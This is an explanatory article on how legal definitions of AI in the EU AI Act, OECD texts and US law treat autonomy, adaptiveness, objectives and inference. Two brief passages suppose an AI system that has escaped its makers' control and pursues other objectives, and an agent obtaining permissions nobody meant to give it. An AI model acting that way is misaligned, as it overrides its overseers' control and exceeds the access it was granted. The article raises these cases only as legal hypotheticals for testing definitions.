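# What legal definitions of artificial intelligence assume about autonomy, adaptiveness and goals

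## What does a legal definition of AI decide, and what does it assume about machines?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on the people who build, sell or use it. A company may have to test a product before selling it, or tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Most of these laws define AI near the beginning, usually in one long sentence, and most of the definitions describe abilities. They describe AI as technology that acts with some independence, learns, works towards objectives, or does what would take thought if a person did it. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* collected one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and found autonomy or decision-making in 54% of them, learning in 46% and objectives in 33%. Because abilities change, a definition that fitted the software of 2019 may not fit the software of 2026 well.

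### What the definition settles

A law's scope is the set of cases to which it applies. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what the law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. The definition of AI belongs to the "what", but the "whom" depends on it. Most AI laws regulate the *AI system*, a working product that takes inputs and produces outputs, usually a trained component called an *AI model* plus the software around it. In EU law, a *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is whoever uses one in a professional capacity. If a product is not an AI system, its maker is not a provider, and officials cannot apply the rules for AI systems to either.

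The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain what counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. A spam filter counts if it learned to recognise spam from e-mails that people had labelled. A chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores each position by hand-written rules does not, because it learns nothing from data. It is a close case, since the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make a system AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition covers.

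Meeting the legal definition of AI may change very little for a product. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no duties under the Act, which reserves them for prohibited practices, high-risk uses and a short list of cases that call for transparency. An ordinary spam filter, for example, is probably an AI system with nothing to comply with. Whether a new kind of product meets the definition is therefore a separate question from whether any resulting duties are appropriate for it.

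Sometimes policymakers get stuck on the definition and never reach the duties. In 2017, New York City's council created a task force on the city's use of automated decision systems. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, reports that a city agency objected that the group's definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal to working out which systems should be subject to oversight.

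### Autonomy, adaptiveness and objectives

*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement. A robot vacuum that crosses the living room while its owner is out has some autonomy, while a vacuum cleaner that somebody pushes has none. Legal definitions tend to require very little. The Commission excludes only systems built for full manual operation, and it counts a program that waits for a person's input if the program then produces the output by itself. Weitzel objects that hardly any software fails such a test. For example, a user who opens a full-screen picture of a dog chooses the goal and leaves the computer to set more than two million pixels without human oversight. A court may well find the example silly, but a requirement of "some degree" of independence does not obviously exclude it.

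*Adaptiveness* is a system's capacity to change its behaviour while in use. Weitzel again uses a vacuum as an example. One version follows fixed instructions: two feet forward, turn left, one foot forward, turn right. Another starts by moving at random, records each collision and uses the record to map the room. Both clean without help, so both have autonomy, but only the mapping version adapts. The spam filter learned from many e-mails, but it is not adaptive if its maker froze it before release. Most drafters who write "learning" do not specify whether they mean learning before or after release. Weitzel considers this a mistake, because a product that keeps learning becomes less like what its developer delivered, and at some point it starts to seem odd to hold the developer responsible for it.

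An *objective* is the goal a system works towards. A thermostat has an objective because it compares the room with the temperature on the dial and runs the boiler until they match. A thermometer has none because it only reports the temperature. The thermostat's objective is explicit, meaning that someone stated it. An objective is implicit when an observer has to infer it from the system's training or behaviour. For example, a video recommender trained on records of what people clicked can behave as though its goal were to keep them watching, even if nobody wrote that goal down.

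Neither autonomy nor an objective requires anything like a mind. A thermostat has both, because it switches the boiler on to reach a target temperature, even while everyone is asleep.

### Reading a definition as a test

A definition works like a checklist in which the connecting words matter as much as the items. Take a toy version:

> An AI system is a system designed to operate with some autonomy, that may adapt after release, and that pursues an objective.

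The sentence names three properties but requires only two. Autonomy and an objective are *required elements*, so a system that lacks either one does not qualify. The word "may" makes adaptiveness an *optional element*, so a system can qualify without it. Similarly, when a real statute lists outputs after "such as", the list gives examples and does not exclude other outputs.

Two small edits change the results a good deal. One replaces "may adapt" with "adapts". The other joins the elements with "or", so that any single property is enough.

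| Product | Properties it has | "may adapt" | "adapts" | joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum that keeps mapping | autonomy, adaptiveness, objective | covered | covered | covered |
| Spam filter frozen at release | autonomy, objective | covered | not covered | covered |
| Thermostat | autonomy, objective | covered | not covered | covered |
| Wall clock | autonomy | not covered | not covered | covered |

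If the definition said "adapts", it would exclude the spam filter and every other product whose maker stops training it before sale, and joining its conditions with "or" would make it cover a wall clock. Arguably, telling the time is the clock's implicit objective, in which case the clock passes the original test too and the word "objective" excludes very little. Drafters do use "or", as in the definition that the US Congress enacted in 2018 for the Department of Defense. It begins with systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, *or* that can learn from experience. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) reprints and analyses this definition.

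No version of the toy definition separates the thermostat from the spam filter. Recent definitions based on a 2019 text by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) add a requirement meant to separate them. The system must infer how to produce its output, whereas a thermostat only follows a rule that a person wrote.

The word "designed" also matters, because the test concerns what the makers built the machine to do. A robot vacuum stays inside the toy definition even if its owner steers it by remote control all day. It is harder to classify a program that a firm builds for step-by-step manual use and a customer connects to other software that runs it unattended overnight. The program now shows autonomy that its makers never designed into it, and the answer may depend on whether a court looks at the original product or at the customer's combination. "Pursues an objective"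 describes conduct, so records of behaviour would settle an argument about it, rather than the design documents that would settle one about "designed".

American courts have already fought over wording of this kind, for a much older technology. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts automatic diallers. It defines one as equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account, received several security alerts from Facebook by text message and sued. Facebook's system had stored the number and had generated nothing at random. The case therefore hung on grammar, as Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, explains. The two sides read the sentence like this:

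- Facebook: (store or produce) **and** generator **and** dial.
- Duguid: (store, **or** produce with a generator) **and** dial.

In 2021 all nine justices of the Supreme Court sided with Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose opinion SCOTUSblog quotes, called the capacity to use a number generator "a necessary feature" of an autodialler. Neither side's reading fits the technology of 2021. Duguid's reading would cover nearly every mobile phone, since phones store and dial numbers. Facebook's leaves out the predictive diallers that telemarketers now mostly use, unless the call plays an artificial or recorded voice. The drafters assumed in 1991 that automatic calling meant number generators, and that assumption was still in the text thirty years later, after the industry had largely switched to other equipment.

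The Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021) notes that the ruling also did not explain "capacity". Three federal appeals courts had taken the word to mean what a device could do at the time of the call, while three others had looked at the functions the device performed. AI definitions that rely on "can" or "designed to" could lead to the same dispute.

Reading a statute as a checklist has limits. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result in Duguid's case but warned against turning interpretation into "a series of if-then computations". The Commission likewise tells readers of the EU definition not to apply it mechanically. Even when the checklist shows what the words require, a court may be reluctant to accept the result, as the justices were with a reading that would have made every phone owner a potential robocaller.

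### Covering too much and covering too little

Schuett describes a legal definition as over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulation, given the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Because both faults depend on the law's purpose, the same definition can work well in one statute and badly in another. This is a practical problem because drafters often copy definitions wholesale between laws with quite different goals, as Cavello and colleagues found in talking to legislative staff.

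A legal definition of AI that rests on a mistaken assumption about capability can cover too much, too little, or sometimes both. Some definitions identify AI by its likeness to human thought, on the assumption that what seems human is powerful. Weitzel's counterexample is ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that imitated a therapist. It looked for keywords and returned stock replies, so a sentence containing "mother" drew the response "Tell me more about your family". The whole script filled a page and a half, yet the program convinced many people that it was intelligent. ELIZA would count as AI under a definition based on likeness to human thought. If likeness is judged by conversation, the definition would also exclude a self-driving car, which doesn't converse.

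Success is also a poor test of whether a system counts as AI. Schuett notes that if the law defined AI as systems that achieve their goals, it would not cover a self-driving car that cannot reliably detect pedestrians. Definitions that list outputs can also leave systems out, though less obviously. The OECD's 2019 definition listed predictions, recommendations and decisions, which arguably excluded programs that generate images or prose, so the EU AI Act's drafters added "content".

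Weitzel makes a similar complaint about the phrase "human-defined objectives" in that 2019 text. Weitzel argues that a system that had escaped its makers' control and was pursuing other objectives would fall outside the definition just when the law was most needed. That doesn't seem to follow, because the 2019 wording covers a system that *can* produce outputs for objectives that humans set, and a runaway system presumably still can. The complaint would work against a definition that depended on what the system was pursuing at the time.

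Whether an over-inclusive or an under-inclusive definition is worse depends on the field. Weitzel would accept an over-inclusive one for autonomous weapons, where the main danger is a developer designing a system to avoid the rule, and an under-inclusive one for telemarketing, where a broad rule might add costs for every maker of mobile apps. O'Shaughnessy would default to a broad definition because simple methods do harm too. The algorithm that UK regulators used to assign school grades in 2020 relied on decades-old statistical techniques, yet it led to the resignation of senior civil servants. A broad definition is also less of a problem where a statute, like the EU's, sorts the systems it covers by risk. Where the same duties apply to every covered system, a definition that includes thermostats becomes a real problem.

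### What an AI agent is

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing actions and using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other programs. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), there is no consensus on what defines an agent, but there is a usual way to build one. Ordinary software runs an AI model, which on its own only turns an input into an output, in a loop. The software gives the model the user's task and some standing instructions, and the model produces a next step, such as searching the customer database for unpaid invoices. The software carries out that step with the right tool, adds the result to the record and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Memory stores information from earlier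 steps and jobs, so an agent's behaviour can change over time even if its model stays the same. Permissions limit which tools the agent can use and what it can do with them, and the people deploying it can require human approval for actions such as payments. IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal, from its action-space, meaning the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. An agent that can only read a database may have exactly the same autonomy as one that can also delete it, and a definition based on autonomy, adaptiveness and objectives does not distinguish between them.

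## Where did the wording of today's definitions come from?

Much of the wording in today's AI laws comes from two short texts. The US Congress enacted one in August 2018 as part of its annual defence act, and the OECD's member countries adopted the other in May 2019 as part of a set of principles for trustworthy AI. Neither imposed anything on companies, because the defence act gave instructions to the Pentagon and the OECD's principles are not binding. Lawmakers who wanted to bind companies later reused the wording, along with some assumptions that had mattered little in the original setting.

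### The defence act and the comparison with people

Section 238(g) of the defence act, which Cavello and colleagues print in full, lists five things that "artificial intelligence" includes:

1. a system that copes with changing, unpredictable conditions "without significant human oversight", or one that gets better at its task by learning from data;
2. a system for tasks that take "human-like" perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
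3. a system whose makers designed it to "think or act like a human", including neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task";
5. a system whose makers designed it to "act rationally", including an "intelligent software agent" or a robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

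A system needs to fit only one of the five. Because the list opens with "includes", it arguably leaves room for systems that fit none of them. Mark Dalton, who analyses the section in the same handbook, concludes that the drafters chose comprehensiveness over precision. That made sense because the Pentagon needed one vocabulary for its military branches, agencies and contractors, and a senior official was about to take charge of its AI strategy. Congress, worried about China, also wanted a legal footing for billions of dollars of spending. If the definition was too broad, the worst result was probably that some spending would be misclassified.

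Items 2, 3 and 4 are *imitation definitions*, which identify AI by its likeness to human cognition. John McCarthy and three colleagues made the same comparison in 1955, when they proposed the summer workshop that gave AI its name. They described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, sorts definitions of AI by whether the machine thinks or acts, and by whether it is measured against humans or ideal rationality. Items 3 and 5 follow that scheme closely. Congress took both items, and most of the wording of section 238(g), from the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, a December 2017 bill that never became law. It left out the bill's statement that the more human-like a system is within its tasks, the more it can be said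 to use AI.

The comparison with human abilities had clear appeal for drafters. A definition built on it names no technique, or names techniques only as examples, so it does not become outdated when researchers switch methods. Readers without technical training feel that they know what it means. And in 2018 there was no agreed measure of intelligence that did not refer to people. But human abilities make a poor legal boundary. Adding up a column of figures is a cognitive task that firms once paid clerks to do, so a pocket calculator arguably falls under item 4.

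The comparison also spread outside the United States. In their 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, UNESCO's member states described AI systems as having a capacity "to learn and to perform cognitive tasks". Custis, Walker and colleagues compare that text with the OECD's in *Lineage Entries*. UNESCO's next sentence, on varying degrees of autonomy, is close to the OECD's wording, so a drafter could evidently use both approaches at once.

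In 2018, "intelligent agent" was a textbook term for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. That class is far wider than today's AI agents, which run a language model in a loop, so the "intelligent software agent" in item 5 is less prescient than it now looks. The drafters were right, perhaps by accident, to write that the agent "achieves goals" without specifying who sets them.

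### What the OECD changed in 2023

The OECD's 2019 text described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Its drafters avoided any comparison with people. The phrase implies that somebody decides what the system is for and the system then produces scores or suggestions to that end, which suited a credit-scoring program very well. The wording spread quickly, helped by the G20 leaders, who in June 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's.

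The organisation's Council replaced the definition on 8 November 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* gives the reason as keeping the text technically accurate, "including with respect to generative AI". A wider revision followed in May 2024, which is why some writers date the new definition to that year. Side by side, the two versions look like this:

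| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| How output arises | the system "can" make it | the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" it |
| Kinds of output | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
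| What the output affects | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Differences between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The change to the objectives matters most for AI agents. *Updates to the OECD's Definition of an AI System Explained* gives examples of goals that nobody stated. Engineers program a self-driving system to obey traffic rules, but the system does not "know" that the rules are meant to protect lives. ChatGPT's makers did not write down its objectives either. It acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The paper also briefly mentions that a system may be "capable of learning new objectives". With that clause, the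 OECD dropped the assumption that a person must have chosen the goal.

Christine Custis, who wrote the entry on the 2019 text in Custis and colleagues, makes the same point about agents. Her example is Constitutional AI, a training method used by the AI company Anthropic in which feedback from an AI model, guided by principles that people wrote, replaces much of the human feedback. Custis suggests that principles are at least one level of abstraction above objectives, so the resulting objectives may not be human-defined. But people still chose the principles and could rewrite them, which weakens the example. An agent that takes a broad instruction and sets the intermediate goals itself would be a better one.

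The OECD's other edits were smaller. It regards "content" as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it thinks the 2019 text already covered a program that writes prose and the new word only removes doubt. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are also real, in that they accept actions from the system and send signals back. A web browser that an agent clicks through is one example. "Adaptiveness" refers to products such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user. The OECD calls it an additional characterisation of an important group of AI systems, so a system that never changes after release still meets the definition.

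The OECD changed the phrase "operate with varying levels" because it could suggest that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time, when the OECD meant only that systems differ from one another. The rejected reading now describes many products better, since a firm can require its agent to ask before every payment one day and let it pay bills without asking the next.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in the same collection as Custis that the revision made the definition less suitable by borrowing terms from machine learning and using them confusingly. The word "infers" is probably the best evidence for that complaint. Engineers use *inference* for running a finished model on new input, as in the OECD's own example of an image recogniser that passes pixels through a neural network and gets a label. But a system that infers *how* to generate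 an output sounds like it is working out a method, which mostly happens earlier, in training.

The OECD (2024) returned to the matter in an explanatory memorandum that March, and took the phrase to cover the building of a system as well as its use. The memorandum also fills in what the one-sentence definition leaves out:

- **Autonomy** includes learning as well as acting without human involvement, and it follows from people delegating it to the system.
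- **Objectives** may be explicit, implicit in rules, implicit in training data, or not fully known in advance. A recommender that gradually works out what each user likes belongs to the last group.
- **Breadth** is deliberate. The definition takes in simple systems along with complex ones, and anyone who applies it in a particular setting may need further criteria to narrow it.

The OECD no longer assumed that people set every objective, but it still assumed that people give AI systems their autonomy. An agent that obtains permissions nobody meant to give it would not fit that assumption well. As for the definition's breadth, the OECD's stated goal was to say what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation", so a legislature that copies the sentence without adding criteria is using it in a way its drafters had warned about.

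### How the EU gave up its list of techniques

The European Commission had the 2019 text in front of it when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It kept "human-defined objectives", added "content" to the outputs two years before the OECD did, and inserted a condition of its own. The software had to use at least one technique from an annex, which had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
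- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The Commission wanted the definition to give legal certainty without going out of date. A company could look up its method in the annex, which the Commission could amend as methods changed. This assumed that software counts as AI because of the technique it uses. On a plain reading, the definition covered a spreadsheet in which a shop fits a trend line to last year's sales, because fitting a trend line is a statistical approach and the forecast is a prediction for an objective that a person defined.

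National governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, tried to fix the list. Their version of December 2022 dropped the statistical group, required "elements of autonomy" and introduced the idea that the system infers how to achieve its objectives. In June 2023 the European Parliament removed techniques from the definition altogether and included the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", about five months before the OECD's Council approved the same phrase. The influence seems to have run both ways. The OECD wrote that its update was a timely chance to align with work in the EU and Japan, and Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported at the time that the OECD expected its wording to end up in the Act.

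The EU's AI Act adopted the OECD's revised definition with alterations. The negotiators who settled the Act in December 2023 took over "infers, from the input it receives" and the reference to implicit objectives, but wrote that a system "may" be adaptive. They also kept "varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just rewritten to prevent a misreading. Custis and colleagues list the Act among the laws that use the OECD's 2019 definition, which was roughly true of the proposal but is not true of the law. The final Act has no annex of techniques, although the Commission's guidelines still include the annex's "search and optimisation methods".

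### US federal law kept the 2019 wording

Congress also copied the OECD's wording, but did so early. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives". The definition, now in the US Code at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), adds that the system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive its environment, abstracts what it perceives into models, and uses those models to formulate options.

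These steps come from a longer description that an OECD expert group published in 2019. The experts allowed for models that people build by hand, but Congress required the analysis to happen "in an automated manner". Congress also dropped the OECD's sentence about autonomy, so the main federal definition of AI does not mention autonomy.

Nathan Walker, who discusses the act in Custis and colleagues, approves of Congress's decision to leave out phrases like "act like a human". He also treats the removal of "without significant human oversight" as a first step towards covering autonomous systems. That seems backwards, because the phrase singled out those systems in the defence act. Without it, the definition covers supervised and unsupervised software alike.

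Walker's criticism of "human-defined objectives" is stronger. Walker argues that agents increasingly set their own aims and work semi-independently, so a definition that ties AI to human aims needs updating. But Walker's proposed replacement, "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", is cautious, since it still requires a person somewhere behind the goal. The present wording may do little harm, because the act keeps the OECD's "can", which would probably keep agents within the definition, as it would Weitzel's runaway system.

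Presidents Biden and Trump used the definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025, and several states have passed laws in a similar style. But the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office refer instead to the earlier definition in the defence act. Walker calls these references incorrect. Congress was free to choose either definition, but its choice leaves federal agencies working with two, and only the defence act's has a test of human likeness.

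On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which changed the government's name for AI but not the legal definition. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are. The order's definition of SI includes everything that meets the 2020 act's definition, so federal law covers the same technologies as before.

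Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Under the order, the term also covers an ordinary spam filter, because the definition requires almost no capability. Giella reported on 6 December that some agencies were still writing "AI".

A new definition may follow. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of super intelligence and any changes to existing references to AI. That put the deadline at 28 November. Wiley Rein expects the draft to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he stressed economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against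 new international bodies that could hold back innovation. The 2018 drafters had similar priorities and wrote the broadest definition in federal law.

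## What does the EU definition assume?

The EU took the OECD's sentence, altered it slightly and attached fines to it. The result is Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published its guidelines on the definition four days later and formally adopted them on 29 July 2025. In them it splits the sentence into seven elements:

| Element | Wording of Article 3(1) | Required? | What the wording assumes |
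|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | "a machine-based system" | yes | AI runs on hardware and software |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | yes | makers decide how independent a system is |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | no | some products keep learning after release and others stay fixed |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | yes | every system works towards something, even if nobody wrote it down |
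| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | yes | AI derives its method, while programmers give ordinary software its method |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | yes, but the list only gives examples | the results are information or choices |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | yes | the results have effects outside the system |

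Lawmakers explained the definition in recital 12 of the Act's preamble. Recitals guide interpretation but create no rules. A court would probably still give recital 12 more weight than the guidelines, because the legislature adopted it.

The machine, output and influence elements exclude very little. The Commission counts quantum computers as machines, and even biological systems if they compute. The lawyer Steffen Groß (2025) points out in *Definition of AI system (Art. 3 AI Act)* that a conventionally programmed video game opponent influences the game world just as one trained by machine learning does. The definition therefore relies on its other elements to separate AI from other software.

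### A low bar for autonomy

Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission asks whether a person manually controls the output or specifies it exactly. In a simple drawing program, every line follows the mouse, so the person controls the output. A person who types 7 × 8 into a pocket calculator doesn't specify 56, so the calculator has enough autonomy to meet this part of the definition.

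Groß thinks that even this is too demanding, because "varying levels" could include a level of zero. Kris Shrishak (2025), in *EU's AI Act*, complains that the guidelines do not settle the point. They come close, because the Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition and excludes systems built solely for manual operation, so zero is not enough. But the minimum above zero is so low that the dispute affects hardly any software. The Commission also writes once of a "reasonable" degree of independence instead of "some", without explaining how much is reasonable. A court that gave weight to that word could require more autonomy.

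The Commission states that a system's capacity to infer brings about its autonomy. If so, every system that meets the inference requirement also meets the autonomy requirement, and deleting "autonomy" from Article 3(1) would hardly change which products it covers. Having more autonomy than the minimum makes no difference to whether a system meets the requirement, so a program that waits for each question and one that works unattended for a week both meet it. The Commission treats that difference as something for the provider to consider when planning human oversight.

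### Learning after release, and goals nobody wrote down

Recital 12 equates adaptiveness with "self-learning capabilities". The Commission adds that an adapted system may give a different result for the same input. A phone keyboard, for example, might start suggesting its owner's nickname after a month. Different results do not prove that a system is adaptive, though, because many chatbots pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question in two ways without having learned anything.

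The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional in the EU definition. As Groß notes, many large language models improve only during training and do not automatically learn from what users type. If the EU had required adaptiveness, the best-known AI products could have fallen outside its AI law.

The Commission describes explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function, a formula that scores a system's errors so that training can reduce them. It says implicit objectives may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

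This account doesn't clearly cover goals set by users. Someone who tells an assistant to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon has stated a goal clearly, but is not the developer and has encoded nothing. The request could count as interaction with the environment, but then a goal stated in plain words would be "implicit", which is an odd use of the term. The gap probably doesn't affect which systems the definition covers, because Article 3(1) does not restrict who may state an objective.

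The recital also separates a system's objectives from its *intended purpose*, the use the provider intends for it, on which many duties depend. In the Commission's example of a company's virtual assistant, the objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while the intended purpose is to help a particular department with particular tasks. Objectives are internal to the system, but the purpose also covers the context of use, such as the instructions for use and the kinds of document that staff may load. The assistant could therefore meet its objective but fail to serve its purpose, for instance if staff loaded last year's price list.

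### Inference separates AI from other software

Only the inference element excludes a thermostat from the definition. Recital 12 calls the capability to infer "a key characteristic" of AI systems and contrasts them with systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

Like the OECD, the Commission takes "infers" to cover both building and using a system, but it ties the phrase "infers how to generate outputs" to the building phase. That is a slightly strained reading of Article 3(1), where the system infers "from the input it receives", since a finished spam filter receives only e-mails to sort. Without this reading, though, a filter that no longer learns after release might not qualify as an AI system. The Commission avoids that result by accepting that an element of the definition may be present in only one phase of a system's life.

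The spam filter's training shows what inference adds. People label a few thousand e-mails as spam or not spam. The training program gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in each e-mail, compares the total with the label and adjusts the weights until it makes few mistakes. Trincado Castán (2024) observes in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* that a high weight on "click" makes sense to a person, while a high weight on "will" or "visit" may not. The filter's rule comes from data and no natural person defined it, so the recital's contrast works well here.

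It works much less well for the other family of techniques that recital 12 counts as AI, "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The standard example is the expert system. Trincado Castán describes MYCIN, a 1972 program that diagnosed patients from blood tests using rules its makers had obtained from doctors. All the rules in such a system come from people, and the machine chains them together. If one rule leads from two symptoms to a suspected infection, and another leads from that infection to a drug, the program can get from the symptoms to the drug even though nobody wrote a rule linking them directly. But ordinary software also chains rules, as when a payroll program calculates gross pay from hours and then tax from gross pay.

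Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds that recital 12 contradicts itself about rules that people define, and argues that the guidelines magnify the contradiction. The Commission's examples support this argument. The guidelines list early expert systems for medical diagnosis among prominent examples of AI. Sixteen paragraphs later, they contrast AI with "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" but give no test for telling the two apart.

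*How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) argues that the basic computing operations of AI do not inherently differ from those of other software. This is true, but it doesn't invalidate the definition, because a law can distinguish systems by where their rules came from, regardless of how the processor executes them. That distinction is reasonably clear for systems that learn from data, but not for expert systems.

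### Systems that infer and still do not count

The guidelines end their discussion of inference with four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

| Group | The Commission's examples | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to optimisation | machine learning that speeds up the cloud calculations in a weather model, or predicts traffic so that a satellite can share out bandwidth | they infer, but do not go beyond "basic data processing" |
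| Basic data processing | a database search for last month's customers, a survey average, a sales dashboard | they follow fixed instructions and never learn |
| Classical heuristics | a chess program that scores positions by predefined rules | it needs no learning from data |
| Simple prediction | forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | a basic statistical rule can match their performance |

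The exclusion of database searches fits the test, since nothing in the search comes from data. But the Commission admits that the aids to optimisation and the simple predictors infer or technically rely on machine learning, so it needs another reason to exclude them. It cites how long people have used a system and how well the system performs.

A little mathematics shows why these exclusions are hard to place. Suppose a shop has recorded its ice-cream sales on *n* days, y₁ to yₙ, and wants one number, c, as its forecast for every future day. The usual method is to choose the c that makes the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − c)², as small as possible. The answer is the average. The shop can do better by using the temperature, x, and forecasting a + bx, with a and b chosen to make Σ(yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)² as small as possible. This is *linear regression*, and the average is the special case in which b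 is zero. To forecast a probability instead, such as the chance of selling out, the shop can put the same sum through an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

This is *logistic regression*. A single classic artificial neuron computes the same function, and a neural network combines many neurons. No step between the average and the network obviously turns data processing into learning. The Commission needed a cutoff somewhere, and excluding the plain average is sensible, but it did not base the cutoff on the structure of the method.

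The guidelines suggest that a system may be basic if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". That would count against the Commission's own examples of AI, such as filters that learn from labelled e-mails, which were common by the early 2000s, and MYCIN, which is older still. The guidelines treat age only as an "indication", but it is an unstable one because every successful technique eventually becomes familiar, as today's language models will.

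Read literally, the definition excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. If a lender trained a large neural network to score loan applicants and it did no better than a simple average, the lender could argue that the network is not AI because it works so badly. Schuett objects to defining AI by success because that would exclude a self-driving car that misses pedestrians, and nearly the same objection applies here.

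### The dispute over regression

The most contested sentence in the guidelines concerns regression, partly because it is hard to parse. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Readers have taken it in different ways:

- Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that systems based on logistic regression are out.
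- The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), where Shrishak works, argues that regression is out only when it serves optimisation, and that it remains in when it helps to make decisions about people.
- On the strict grammar, the sentence excludes systems that speed up regression and leaves regression itself alone.

ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) bases its reading on a later paragraph, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve computing performance with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". A benefits office that fits a logistic regression to past claims and uses it to score new applicants makes the second kind of adjustment. ICCL also relies on recital 12, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL takes any one of the three to be enough, and a regression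 meets this test because it learns its weights from data.

ICCL's reading seems better, since the guidelines cannot narrow the Act and the recital's words easily fit regression. Still, a company that wanted to avoid the Act could cite Bertuzzi's reading, and its lawyers could add that Data Protection Report expected businesses to welcome the exclusion. Shrishak notes that national authorities remain free to interpret the Act differently from the Commission.

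How one unclear sentence is read can decide whether a simple statistical system used for high-stakes decisions carries a full set of duties or none. Judging eligibility for essential public benefits, for example, is one of the Act's high-risk uses, and a regression can do it on a laptop. The British exam-grading algorithm of 2020 was also a high-stakes system built on old statistical methods. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, suspects that not much depends on the reading. It describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep", with its main duties on a narrow set of uses, and expects the sophisticated technology that those uses need to be clearly AI in most cases. That is a fair point about self-driving cars or face recognition, but a weaker one about welfare decisions.

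### The European Law Institute's alternative

ICCL complains mainly that the guidelines let too much out. The European Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers and legal scholars, worries that they let too much in. Its scientific director, the law professor Christiane Wendehorst, and the AI researcher Bernhard Nessler had drafted a different method before the guidelines appeared, as European Law Institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024) records. They would judge a system by three factors:

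1. how much data or specialist knowledge went into its development;
2. how much know-how it creates while it runs;
3. how far its outputs lack a single formally correct answer.

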